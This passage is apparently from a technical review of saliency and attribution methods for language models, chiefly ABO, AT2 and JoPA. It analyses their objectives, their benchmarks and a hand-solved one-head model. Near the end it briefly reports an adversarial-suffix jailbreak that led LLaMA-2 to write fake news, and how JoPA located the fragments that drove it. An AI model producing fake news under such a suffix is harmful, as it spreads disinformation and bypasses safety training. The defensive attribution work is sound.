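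The penalty also, oddly, keeps shrinking as a bias becomes more negative, rather than being smallest at zero. A softmax gives the same weights if the same number is subtracted from all its inputs, so when the target is a single token, lowering every bias equally reduces L without changing the model's behaviour. The objective therefore has no finite minimum, and the scores depend on where the optimisation stops. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 200 steps of 0.01 can shift a bias by roughly 2. Zhang and colleagues don't give the scale of the random starting values, which could be large enough compared with that shift to make up a noticeable part of the final scores.

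The paper describes the learned bias as the minimal perturbation required for a token to affect the output. The objective doesn't support this description, because finding a minimal perturbation would require penalising the bias's distance from zero, for example with |α_i|.

The last step turns the biases into scores that sum to one. Since biases can be negative, the scores depend on the normalisation method. Zhang and colleagues refer to "bias magnitudes" but give no formula. If they mean absolute values, a token whose attention the optimiser strongly reduced would count as important. Applying the sigmoid to each bias before dividing by the total would avoid this.

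### Why the biases are shared, and why ABO ignores the original attention

Early versions of ABO gave each token a separate bias in every head and layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, this did not make the attributions more accurate, and it made the optimisation slower and less stable because interactions between layers amplified noise in the gradients. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a 1,000-token prompt would need about a million separate biases instead of 1,000 shared ones. The optimisation runs for at most 200 steps, so the shared version plausibly works better, but Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the comparison.

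A shared bias raises attention to a token in every head, including heads where that does nothing or lowers the target's probability. In AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead weight the heads separately, because averaging attention over them gives unreliable attributions.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* also uses a separate bias for each head and layer, but trains it with the rest of the model. That bias comes to approximate the average attention logit a token receives, especially in the deeper layers, so it reflects how prominent the token is in general. ABO fits its biases to one output on one prompt, so they could in principle single out a token that is rarely prominent.

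ABO also leaves the model's original attention out of its scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that the original weights mix real influence with the tendencies of individual heads, such as attending to certain positions, and that adding them to the bias would obscure the result. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also criticises attention scores, because they often miss influence that reaches the output indirectly through several tokens or through the feed-forward networks. ABO's biases can reflect some of this indirect influence because the derivatives pass through the whole model. The original attention still affects the biases, since the factor A_j in the derivative is the weight that the model already gives the token, apart from the effect of the current biases.

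### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The main evidence for ABO comes from the original prompts with a single hidden password, which begin with general instructions to the model (the system prompt). Zhang and colleagues first check that the model answers correctly. They then compute a score for every token and measure

Hit Ratio = saliency on the system prompt, secret message and question / total saliency

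The irrelevant text is unrelated to the password, so a perfect method would reach 100%. A method that gives every token the same score reaches only the percentage of prompt tokens that are relevant. The metric doesn't measure how a method divides the scores among the relevant tokens.

The baselines include AT2, gradient lengths, gradient times input, TokenSHAP, AtMan and TDD (token distribution dynamics). AtMan perturbs the model's attention to individual tokens and measures the effect, so it is closely related to ABO. TDD converts the model's internal states into distributions over the vocabulary and tracks how they shift. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest prompts, averaged over different positions of the message. AT2 was the best baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt length.

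| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Equal scores | AT2 | ABO | Relevant vs irrelevant token, AT2 | Relevant vs irrelevant token, ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1,000 | 7.50% | 21.15% | 41.75% | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,000 | 1.88% | 6.62% | 18.83% | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 7.20% | 20.43% | 45.34% | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 0.72% | 5.59% | 15.43% | 8.2 | 25.2 |
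| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 1,000 | 8.20% | 21.76% | 38.89% | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 10,000 | 0.82% | 4.99% | 15.44% | 6.4 | 22.1 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. If a share q of the tokens is relevant and the Hit Ratio is H, the average score of a relevant token is H(1 − q) / (q(1 − H)) times that of an irrelevant one.

ABO has the highest Hit Ratio in every case. Its lead over the best older method ranges from 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points, a little less than the 10 to 30% that Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract. But more than half of ABO's saliency falls on irrelevant text even in the best case, and about 85% does in the 10,000-token prompts.

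For AT2 and ABO, the last two columns suggest a milder conclusion than that of Zhang and colleagues, who interpret the falling Hit Ratios as a collapse of saliency methods in long prompts. A 10,000-token prompt for Mistral contains only about 72 relevant tokens, so even small scores on the other 9,928 add up. For both methods, the contrast between an average relevant token and an average irrelevant one more than doubles between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The password could therefore stand out more clearly on a heat map of the longer prompt, even though its share of the total score is smaller. Gradient lengths do get worse, with the contrast on LLaMA2-7B dropping from 1.6 at 1,000 tokens to 1.2 at 4,000. Gradient times input reaches 1.68% at 4,000 tokens, less than it would if all tokens had equal scores.

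In the example that Zhang and colleagues show for AT2, much of the misplaced saliency falls on frequent function words and punctuation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) independently report in *Focus-LIME* that attributions become diluted in long prompts when a method perturbs too many features. They address this by having a second model select a small part of the prompt before the detailed attribution starts.

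In the version with multi-token passwords, ABO reached 38.32% on LLaMA2-7B at 1,000 tokens, compared with 15.37% for AT2. On Mistral-7B at 10,000 tokens, it reached 13.18%, compared with 5.41% for AtMan. Zhang and colleagues define the objective for one target token and don't describe how they combined several. The scores could depend on whether they learned one set of biases for the whole password or averaged separate sets for each token.

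### Pruning prompts by score

The Hit Ratio depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring all of AT2's scores, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged but put more of the total on the top tokens. ABO has a penalty intended to concentrate its scores, so some of its lead could come from that concentration. Pruning is a useful second test because it depends only on the ranking.

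Zhang and colleagues pruned prompts from 2wikimqa_e, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages in the LongBench benchmark. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens first and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Share of tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient length | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
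| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| 97% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 15.6% |

When up to 50% of the text is pruned, the choice of method hardly affects accuracy. ABO's advantage appears when very little text remains and is largest at 95% pruning, where its accuracy is 15 points higher than AT2's. The pattern is the same for the other two models. At 95% pruning, ABO's accuracy is 40.3% on Qwen3-8B and 47.0% on Mistral-Small-24B, compared with 30.0% and 32.5% for AT2. ABO's success in the password test is therefore not just due to how its scores are scaled.

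The zeros in the table are surprising, because Zhang and colleagues describe the task as multiple choice, and guessing should get some answers right. Perhaps the model no longer gives a valid answer because the pruning has removed parts of the question or the options. In that case, some of ABO's lead at 95% may come from preserving the question and the instructions rather than from finding the right evidence. Reporting accuracy with the question protected from pruning would separate the two explanations.

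Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning unnecessary tokens could make models run faster. However, ABO needs a target before it can score anything, and each optimisation step takes a forward and a backward pass through the full prompt. Finding the unnecessary tokens with ABO therefore takes many times more computation than answering the question once. On a 10,000-token prompt, leave-one-out would take even more computation than ABO, but AT2 would take far less.

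### Steering the output

In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the scores to decide which words to edit. In the first, they took 1,225 prompts known to elicit toxic text and used words from a list of toxic terms as targets. They replaced the highest-scoring prompt tokens with spaces and had Mistral-7B generate 20 tokens. Average toxicity, as rated by the classifier Perspective API, fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2.

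In the second, they replaced the single highest-scoring token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative" or "positive". With ABO, 89.7% of the continuations were negative after the first replacement and 81.5% were positive after the second. The figures were 80.2% and 68.3% for TokenSHAP, and 53.6% and 46.4% without any edit. These results show that ABO chose better places for the word than the other methods did. They don't show how much the choice of place contributed overall, because inserting "negative" anywhere would probably make the text more negative, and there is no comparison with replacing a random token.

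Zhang and colleagues collected 50 word problems from the GSM8K dataset that a model had answered incorrectly because it misread or overlooked part of the text. In one problem, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% "of the remaining" take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model had to find the percentage who take hip-hop. It took 25% of all 20 students and answered 55%. With a positive bias on the word "remaining", it took 25% of the remaining 16 students and gave the right answer, 60%. Biases of this kind corrected the model's answers to 45 of the 50 problems.

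The experimenters chose the biased words by hand and didn't use the optimisation, so this result is evidence about steering, not about ABO's ability to find important tokens. The experiment also has no controls, such as rerunning the model without a bias or biasing other words. The model had already failed all 50 problems, so if its answers vary between runs, it would probably get some right on a second attempt without any bias.

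The published examples also raise doubts about the count. Zhang and colleagues print six corrected problems, and two end with a wrong answer. In one, an employee earns 600 a month and gets a yearly raise of 10% of the initial salary. After three years she earns 600 + 3 × 60 = 780 a month, or 9,360 a year, but the supposedly correct answer is 10,541.52, the result of four compounded raises. In the other, about doorbell rings, the final answer is 605 both before and after the correction, but the rings in the corrected reasoning add up to 20 + 25 + 600 + 60 = 705.

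### Known limits and later work

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ABO's results vary between runs and between examples. They attribute this to the non-convex objective, which can lead the optimiser to different biases depending on where it starts. As a remedy, they propose training a model to predict the biases directly, which would also reduce computation. Their figures are averages over three runs without error bars, so the smaller differences between methods are hard to judge.

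They also expect token interactions to cause more error as models grow. Their stress test mainly covers prompts where the model has to retrieve a fact, and they want to extend it to dialogue, images and multi-step reasoning.

Reasoning could be especially difficult for ABO, because the prompt then influences the answer partly through text that the model has generated itself, and ABO has biases only for the prompt. Some newer methods address this directly, such as FlashTrace (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026), which follows the attribution back through the intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps.

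Independent replications of ABO are hard to find, and the closest later work tests other methods. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) introduced a score based on the strongest single path of attention from a token to the answer. They compared it with the effect of replacing tokens, using retrieval tasks and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, with random tokens of the same kind, then repeated this with a second set of replacements. The rank correlation between the scores and the average effects was 0.52 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 between the effects of the two sets of replacements.

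Jin and colleagues' main comparisons leave out methods that need gradients, extra runs or training, which would exclude ABO, but the results are still relevant to it. They tested attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention matrices across layers and also appears in Zhang and colleagues' stress test. They found that it mostly ranks tokens by position, with early tokens scoring highest. This supports the suspicion that some saliency methods give tokens high scores for their prominent position rather than their influence.

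They also found that the strongest path from the token containing the answer nearly always reached the end of the prompt in a single jump. Retrieval may therefore be an unusually easy case for attention-based methods, which makes it harder to generalise from the password prompts. Their score takes only a few milliseconds per prompt once the model has run, so it would be a hard baseline for a slower method like ABO to beat.

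## Whether one bias per token can represent interacting causes

ABO adjusts all its biases together, so interactions between tokens influence the scores. But no single score can represent an interaction between two tokens, so a reader would have to infer it from the pattern of the biases.

A model small enough to solve by hand shows when such an inference could work. The derivation below is original and unpublished, and nobody has checked it on a trained language model.

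### A model with one attention head

Let a single attention head read the prompt from its last position. For each token j, let w_j be the exponential of its original attention logit, and let u_j = exp(α_j) be the factor by which its bias multiplies w_j. The attention weight of token j is

A_j = w_j u_j / Σ w_k u_k

where the sum covers all the tokens. A bias of zero means u_j = 1. ABO's penalty σ(α_j) becomes u_j / (1 + u_j), so the loss is

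L = −log p + λ Σ u_j / (1 + u_j)

where p is the probability of the target. The cases below differ only in how p depends on the attention weights.

### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose that tokens 1 and 2 are identical, like two statements of the same password, with w = 1 and the same value vector. Keep the biases of the other tokens, the distractors, at zero, and let D be the sum of their exponentials. The pair's share of the attention is

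A₁ + A₂ = (u₁ + u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ + D)

Both copies supply the same information, so the output depends only on the sum u₁ + u₂. The penalty, however, depends on how the copies divide that sum. For a sum of 4, some possible divisions are:

| u₁ and u₂ | Biases α₁ and α₂ | Penalty divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.10 and 0 | 1.25 |
| 3.87 and 0.13 | 1.35 and −2.0 | 0.91 |
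| 4 and 0 | 1.39 and −∞ | 0.80 |

The output is the same in every row, but the equal split has the highest penalty. This is because u/(1 + u) is concave, so adding to a token with a high u raises the penalty less than adding the same amount to a token with a low u. Whatever the sum, the loss is lowest when one copy has all of it. The difference is larger with ten copies, where an equal split of 4 has a penalty of 2.86.

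The optimiser doesn't compare the rows directly. It follows the slope of the loss, and the bias of copy j rises only if

G > λ / (1 + u_j)²

where G is the rate at which log p increases with the sum. The copy with the higher u therefore has the lower threshold. At u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 1, the thresholds are λ/16 and λ/4, and if G lies between them, the first bias rises while the second falls. ABO starts from random biases, so chance can decide which copy looks like the cause and which looks irrelevant.

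If the run stops while G is still above both thresholds, both biases are still rising and the map shows both copies. Stopping early could therefore produce a more informative map than finishing the optimisation.

Statisticians use concave penalties to explain data with as few variables as possible. Zhang and Xin (2014), in *Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty*, study a family of penalties that includes 2u/(1 + u), which is twice ABO's. They prove that splitting a sum between two variables never lowers the penalty. For linear problems, they also show that a local minimum uses only linearly independent columns of the data, so it can't use two identical columns. ABO's problem isn't linear, but the two copies play the same role as identical columns. The usual drawback of concave penalties, which *Distributed recovery of jointly sparse signals under communication constraints* (2016) notes,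 is that the global minimum is hard to find.

Leaving out a duplicate is fine in a short description of the data but misleading in an account of what a model used. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the term hindsight bias for a related mistake, concluding that a model ignored an input because the input can be dropped. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input always kept a single digit, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to solve the task. Two methods that optimise noise separately for each example also gave low scores to some of the digits the network had to count.

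Real copies are rarely identical, because they occur at different positions. If the model originally attends more to the first copy, the loss is lowest when the bias is on that copy, which would be a reasonable answer, but the optimiser may not find this solution. Suppose it has reached u₂ = 4 and pushed u₁ close to zero. The threshold is then λ for the first copy and λ/25 for the second. The first copy's bias will keep falling unless the model's original attention to that copy was more than 25 times as strong as its attention to the second.

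The one-head model also treats some additive causes as duplicates. A review might contain two different compliments whose value vectors raise the positive score equally. The score again depends only on A₁ + A₂, and therefore on u₁ + u₂. If D = 98, the two compliments together get 2.0% of the attention and one alone gets 1.0%, so their effects add up. If D = 0.1, they get 95% together and one alone gets 91%, so either compliment is nearly sufficient. In both cases, the penalty is lowest when only one compliment has a raised bias.

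### Complementary causes

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the head alone can't multiply the contributions of two tokens. A feed-forward network after it can. Suppose that the result is p = 4A₁A₂, which reaches 1 when each token has half of the attention. Then

log p = log 4 + log A₁ + log A₂

If either weight approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so the optimiser can't drop one token as it can with a duplicate. The slope of log p with respect to α₁ is 1 − 2A₁, and the penalty's slope is at most λ/4, so even with λ = 1, both biases rise as long as each token has less than 3/8 of the attention.

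ABO therefore finds both tokens, an advantage over any method that tests each token alone against a blank prompt. But its map can't show that the tokens cause the output jointly. Taking the logarithm of the formula turns the product into a sum, and the only remaining link between the tokens is that they compete for the same attention. Two independent causes could produce the same pair of raised biases, for example if a separate head attended to each token and the heads' effects on the log-odds added up.

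Two equally necessary tokens can receive unequal scores. Factors of 4 and 1 have the same product as factors of 2 and 2 but a slightly lower penalty, 1.30 instead of 1.33. With a strong penalty and a long prompt, this difference can outweigh the extra competition for attention.

In the induction example from the first section, "Tamsin Orlov … Tamsin", a bias on the first "Tamsin" strengthens the early head's link between "Tamsin" and "Orlov" but also draws the later head's attention away from "Orlov". ABO can record only the net effect, because its bias applies to every query. The bias in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* likewise represents a preference for a token regardless of the query, while a separate term measures how well a particular query and key match.

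An attention bias could misrepresent the second "Tamsin" even more. This token matters because of its query, but the bias only changes how strongly the model attends to a token as a key. Since the second "Tamsin" is the last token of the prompt, raising its bias only makes it attend more to itself and less to "Orlov". ABO could well lower its bias, even though the model would have no reason to predict "Orlov" without it.

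### Reversing causes

To model "never" and "fails", let the log-odds of a positive classification be

z = −A₁ − A₂ + 12A₁A₂

Each word alone lowers z, but together they raise it if they get enough attention. The product of two attention weights can't exceed ¼, so its coefficient has to be fairly large.

When both words have the same weight a, raising either bias increases z only if a is above 1/12. If the pair causes the positive classification, z is above zero, so a must be above 1/6. Both biases then tend to rise, and "never" and "fails" each appear to be positive on their own. This would lead a reader to expect that deleting "never" only weakens the positive classification, when it actually makes the classification negative.

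If both weights start below 1/12, the optimiser lowers both biases instead. This could happen when someone asks about an output that the model did not produce. In the detoxification experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues took their target words from a predefined list. The same pair can look helpful or harmful depending on how much attention it has at the start, even though the formula for z doesn't change.

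### The level of the biases

ABO also optimises the distractors' biases, which the calculations so far kept at zero. The loss then has no finite minimum, as the previous section explained, and in long prompts, lowering all biases equally can reduce the loss far more than raising the target's probability could. Lowering 1,000 biases from zero to −2 cuts the penalty from 500λ to 119λ, which reduces the loss by 38 when λ = 0.1. Raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 1 would reduce it by only 0.69.

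The preference for a single copy also weakens as the biases fall, because u/(1 + u) is almost a straight line when u is small. If all the factors in the table of copies shrink to a hundredth of their values, the loss is 0.0385λ for one loaded copy and 0.0392λ for an equal split. In the limit, the loss is the same for every split. The starting values and the number of steps then determine how the copies share the credit, so the equal loss doesn't make ABO divide it fairly.

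Shifting every bias by the same amount can also change the Hit Ratio, even though it leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, 75 of them relevant, and the scores are the sigmoids of the biases. If the relevant tokens have a bias of 2 and the others 0, the Hit Ratio is 12.5%. Subtracting 2 from every bias raises it to 25.4%, and subtracting more brings it close to 37.5%.

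Stopping once the target's probability converges can't settle the level, because an equal shift of all biases doesn't affect the probability.

A key without a bias would fix the overall level of the prompt biases. If the target comes later in the answer, the tokens generated before it are such keys, and lowering every prompt bias would move attention towards them. Some models also have a built-in key that would do this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) studies attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first one, that receive a lot of attention without necessarily contributing information. It finds that learnable key biases, which add an extra key to the attention computation, can take over this role. ABO would have no bias for this extra key because it isn't a prompt token.

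Sinks also make a high score harder to interpret, because a useful bias can fall on a token with no relevant content. Raising the first token's bias has the same effect on attention as lowering every other token's bias by the same amount. *ZeroTuning* (2026) reports that steering attention to the initial token improves performance more than earlier methods that had to identify task-specific tokens.

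### Causes that already have the model's attention

When the target's probability is already close to 1, extra attention can hardly raise it. Suppose that in the one-head model p equals the attention weight A of a single token, A starts at 0.99, and λ = 0.1. The slope of log p is 1 − A = 0.01, while the penalty's slope at a bias of zero is 0.025, so the bias falls. With the distractors' biases fixed at zero, it settles at about −0.78, where the target's probability is still 0.98. The only token that causes the output therefore gets the lowest bias in the prompt, although leave-one-out would have given it the highest score.

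Redundant causes are more prone to this problem because they share the slope. If one token receives 80% of the attention, its slope is 0.2, well above the penalty's 0.025. If ten copies share the same 80%, each has a slope of only 0.02, so all ten biases start to fall. A fact that appears ten times in the prompt could then receive less credit than a minor fact that appears once.

Saturation evidently doesn't dominate ABO's results on real models. Zhang and colleagues tested only prompts the model answered correctly, and ABO still gave relevant tokens several times the score of irrelevant ones. Perhaps the starting probabilities were not very high, or the attention was spread over enough heads and tokens to leave room for improvement. Reporting the Hit Ratio separately for low and high starting probabilities would show how much saturation matters.

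### How far the one-head model applies

The most obvious objection to this analysis is that ABO shares each bias across hundreds of heads, which Zhang and colleagues found made the optimisation more stable. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of an attention head, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output. The heads of BERT, the model it tests, have 64 dimensions, so for a 1,000-token prompt, one head's weights could change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting its output. Identical copies are the simplest case, but any token whose value vector is a combination of others can be partly replaced by them.

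If every head had its own biases, the optimiser could drift along these directions in each head separately. A shared bias has to work for all heads, layers and positions at once, which probably removes most of this freedom. Sharing the bias doesn't help with two statements of the same fact if most heads process them the same way.

Sharing also makes additive causes easier to find. If different heads specialise in the two compliments in the earlier example, each compliment can raise the target separately, so optimisation can favour raising both biases. The one-head model therefore probably overstates how often ABO would drop an additive cause.

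The tests on real prompts also favour ABO, but they were not designed to detect these problems. A method could assign all the saliency to one of two copies of the secret message and still reach a Hit Ratio of 100%, and the standard password prompts contain only one copy.

Pruning is a better test for complementary causes. The questions in 2wikimqa_e often require information from more than one passage, and ABO kept accuracy higher than the other methods did when only 5% of the text remained. This agrees with the derivation, in which the optimiser can't drop either half of a complementary pair. For redundant causes, pruning favours methods that concentrate attribution on one copy, because the shorter prompt needs only one.

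The risk is greater when someone uses the scores to prevent an output. If a prompt contains two triggers for toxic text and ABO marks only one, deleting the marked words leaves the other trigger in place. Unmarked second triggers might explain part of the toxicity that remained in Zhang and colleagues' detoxification experiment, although a prompt can also lead to toxic text for many other reasons.

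### Possible repairs

None of the following changes seems to have been tested on ABO, but some have close relatives in other methods.

The simplest way to tell substitutes from complementary tokens is to run ABO from many random starts and compare the maps. If two tokens are equal copies, one would tend to score high when the other scores low, whereas complementary tokens would score high together. Three runs are too few for this test, since the same copy would score higher in all three a quarter of the time. With ten runs, the chance falls to 1 in 512. Averaging the maps would give the copies similar scores, but it would hide the alternation that identifies them as substitutes. If the model clearly favours the first copy, every run might give that copy a high score and the other a low one.

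A more direct approach is to suppress a high-scoring token and optimise again. If another token's bias rises and the target recovers, the two are probably redundant. If no set of biases restores the target, the suppressed token was necessary. For a shortlist of ten tokens, this takes ten more optimisations of 50 to 200 steps, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Running the model on all 1,024 masked versions of those ten tokens would usually take less computation and would reveal every interaction among them. But optimising again can find a substitute outside the shortlist without testing thousands of candidates one at a time.

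Penalising α² instead of σ(α) in the loss would remove the incentive to lower every bias. It would also favour an equal split between two copies, provided that each copy's bias in that split is below 1. Above 1, α² is concave in u too, so the penalty would again favour concentration on one copy. The squared penalty would also make the map less sparse, so more saliency might fall on irrelevant text.

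Replacing log p with the log-odds would help with saturation. In the example where a token gets 99% of the attention, the slope rises from 0.01 to 1, and the bias goes up instead of down. This works because p equals the attention weight in that example. If the log-odds themselves level off as attention increases, the slope stays small.

Another option is to remove the arbitrary part of the result afterwards. Brunner and colleagues do this for attention weights by subtracting the component that has no influence on a head's output, and they call the result effective attention. Two tokens with identical value vectors then get equal weights, however the model had divided its attention between them. Some of these weights can be negative, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. Both projections apply to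 a single head, and it is unclear how to extend them to biases shared by the whole model.

ABO could also give similar tokens a common bias. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) similarly suppress the model's attention to tokens with similar embeddings together, noting that suppressing one token at a time often fails when the input contains redundant information, especially in images, where one object covers several patches. In ABO, a common bias should work for repeated words and perhaps close synonyms. It would be less reliable for "doctor" and "patient" in the story prompt, which may be redundant but mean different things.

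Zhang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the biases. Results from De Cao and colleagues' method, DiffMask, offer some encouragement. DiffMask trains a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden states which tokens the model can do without. In the counting task, the classifier gave equal credit to all the digits that the network had to count. On a sentiment model, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across five training runs. When De Cao and colleagues optimised the masks separately for each example, as ABO does with its biases, the results resembled those of the exact search. But a predictor trained to reproduce ABO's finished biases could learn their errors. DiffMask avoids this by training its classifier on the masking objective itself, over many examples.

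Separate biases for pairs of tokens seem like the most natural way to represent interactions, but they would describe how information moves between positions, which isn't the same as an interaction in the output. When the last position attends to two tokens and a feed-forward network multiplies their contributions, the tokens interact without any link between them. Pair biases could be added directly to the attention logits, since each logit already belongs to a query and a key. In the induction example, such a bias could strengthen the link from the second "Tamsin" to "Orlov" without affecting other queries. A long prompt would need a huge number of these biases, however. In the one-head model, only the last position has a query, so pair biases would reduce to the same single number per token.

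## Searching for sets of tokens instead of scoring each one

The simplest way to report that an output depends on two tokens together is to name the pair. Some methods therefore search for a set of tokens and return it as the explanation.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

Suppose that the output counts as present when the target is at least some threshold t. A set S of tokens is necessary if masking it destroys the output, and sufficient if keeping only S preserves the output:

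necessary: v(all tokens except S) < t

sufficient: v(S) ≥ t

Philosophers have more demanding accounts of both words, but here they only describe what happens on masked prompts. A necessary or sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also qualifies. Without this condition, the whole prompt would usually be both necessary and sufficient, which explains nothing. With a threshold of ½, the idealised pairs from the first section have these minimal sets:

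| Pair | Minimal necessary sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| Redundant | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| Reversing | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |

The sets distinguish complementary from redundant causes, which two equal scores can't do. They don't distinguish complementary from reversing causes, because falling below the threshold shows only that the classification is no longer positive, not that it has turned negative. An additive pair can resemble either of the first two rows, depending on the threshold. At 0.8 the output needs both tokens, and at 0.4 either token is enough.

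When a prompt states a password twice and then asks for it, the output requires the question and at least one copy of the password. The minimal sufficient sets are the question with the first copy and the question with the second copy. The minimal necessary sets are the question alone and the two copies together. If adding text never destroys an output, the complete list of minimal sufficient sets predicts the result for every masked prompt, because the output appears exactly when at least one of those sets is fully unmasked.

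Reversing causes can break this rule. With a threshold of −0.5, masking "never" in "never fails" removes the output because the target falls to −1. Masking both words raises the target to 0, so the output counts as present again.

Listing every minimal sufficient set is rarely practical. For example, if an output needs any 10 of 20 tokens, it has 184,756 such sets. Most methods return only one.

### JoPA's search for k tokens

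JoPA, short for joint prompt attribution, searches for a necessary set of a fixed size k. The method was originally XPROMPT. It got its present name in a revised preprint, *JOPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), and appeared at the ACL conference as *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its objective is to find the k tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original response:

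minimise p(response | prompt without S), where S has exactly k tokens

A 100-token prompt has 161,700 sets of three tokens, too many to try. JoPA starts with one backward pass on the full prompt, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each token fades out. The k tokens with the largest absolute rates form the starting set.

JoPA then proposes swapping one token in the set with one from the rest of the prompt, favouring tokens with large gradients in both draws. It runs the model with the new set masked and keeps the swap only if the original response becomes less probable. The rule for the draws is slightly odd because the token in the set with the largest gradient is the most likely to be proposed for removal, but the acceptance test keeps that token unless its replacement makes the response less probable.

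Chang and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the search ends at a set that no single swap can improve, but this set can be far from the best. Suppose A and B are two copies of a fact, and C and D each contribute a little independently. Masking C or D alone lowers the probability of the response from 1 to 0.9, masking both lowers it to 0.8, and masking A and B together lowers it to 0. At the full prompt, the gradients of A and B are zero because either copy is enough without the other, so with k = 2 JoPA starts from C and D. Replacing C with A would raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, so JoPA rejects this swap and every other swap that brings in only one copy, and it never reaches A and B. Copies in real text are rarely perfect, so their gradients may be large enough to guide the search, and restarting from random sets would also help.

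The fixed size creates a different problem when the causes are complementary. Masking either token of a complementary pair already removes the output, so the choice of the other token makes no difference. With k = 2, JoPA could return one cause and an irrelevant word. With a reversing pair, masking one token lowers the target to −1 and masking both lowers it only to 0, so one cause and an irrelevant word score better than the actual pair. Redundant causes are the only one of the three patterns in which selecting both tokens scores better than selecting one of them and an irrelevant word.

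### What the experiments found

In the preprint, Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They took about 110 prompts from each of three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), tldr_news (newsletter items that need a headline) and MHC (mental-health questions). With k = 3, they compared JoPA with random removal, two attention scores, integrated gradients and the Captum library's leave-one-out implementation.

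The table shows the original response's probability after masking, as a fraction of its probability on the full prompt. The figures are averages per response token, so the effect on a whole response is much larger. For example, a ten-token response with a ratio of 0.549 becomes about 400 times less probable.

| Model | Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
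| LLaMA-2 | Alpaca | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA-2 | tldr_news | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2 | MHC | 0.958 | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna | Alpaca | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna | tldr_news | 0.891 | 0.821 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna | MHC | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

JoPA has the lowest ratio in every row, but its lead over leave-one-out is large only for LLaMA-2 on tldr_news and is between 0.03 and 0.07 in the other rows. JoPA also has an advantage here because its search minimises the same probability that the test measures. A fairer comparison is to have the model write a new response to the masked prompt and measure how similar in meaning it is to the original response. JoPA still does best, with the lowest similarity, but sometimes only narrowly. On Vicuna with tldr_news, the similarity is 0.772 for JoPA and 0.775 for leave-one-out.

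Most of the benefit comes from the swaps rather than the starting set. One test tracked the log-probability of the original response, where lower is better. It fell from −42.4 to −69.4 over 50 steps with the gradient start, and from −33.9 to −66.4 with a random start. The run with the gradient start still improved by about 2 between steps 40 and 50, so 50 steps may not be enough to reach even a set that no single swap can improve.

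JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2, while Captum took 1,170 to 1,807 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, because Captum processed the response one token at a time. A more efficient leave-one-out would score the whole response in one run for each masked token. On these prompts, mostly under 140 words, that would probably take about as long as JoPA.

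The clearest evidence of a joint cause comes from a single prompt about publishing a book. Masking either "publish" or "publishing" hardly changed the response, but masking both changed it substantially. Unlike in the "doctor" and "patient" example, this redundancy was measured on a real model. But Chang and colleagues don't report how often JoPA's sets contain such pairs, so the averages in the table could come mainly from tokens that matter separately.

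A necessary set can also consist of words that make the question intelligible. For a question about what happens to the price of a good when demand rises, JoPA selected "supply", "price" and "demand". Without them, the model replied that the question was not coherent. These words are necessary for the original answer, but they would be necessary for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

Necessary sets are most useful for preventing an output. In one case, an adversarial suffix (a string of apparent nonsense that gets a model to ignore its safety training) made LLaMA-2 write fake news. JoPA identified two fragments of the suffix, "Sud" and "he", and deleting them made the attack fail.

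### Suppressing similar tokens together

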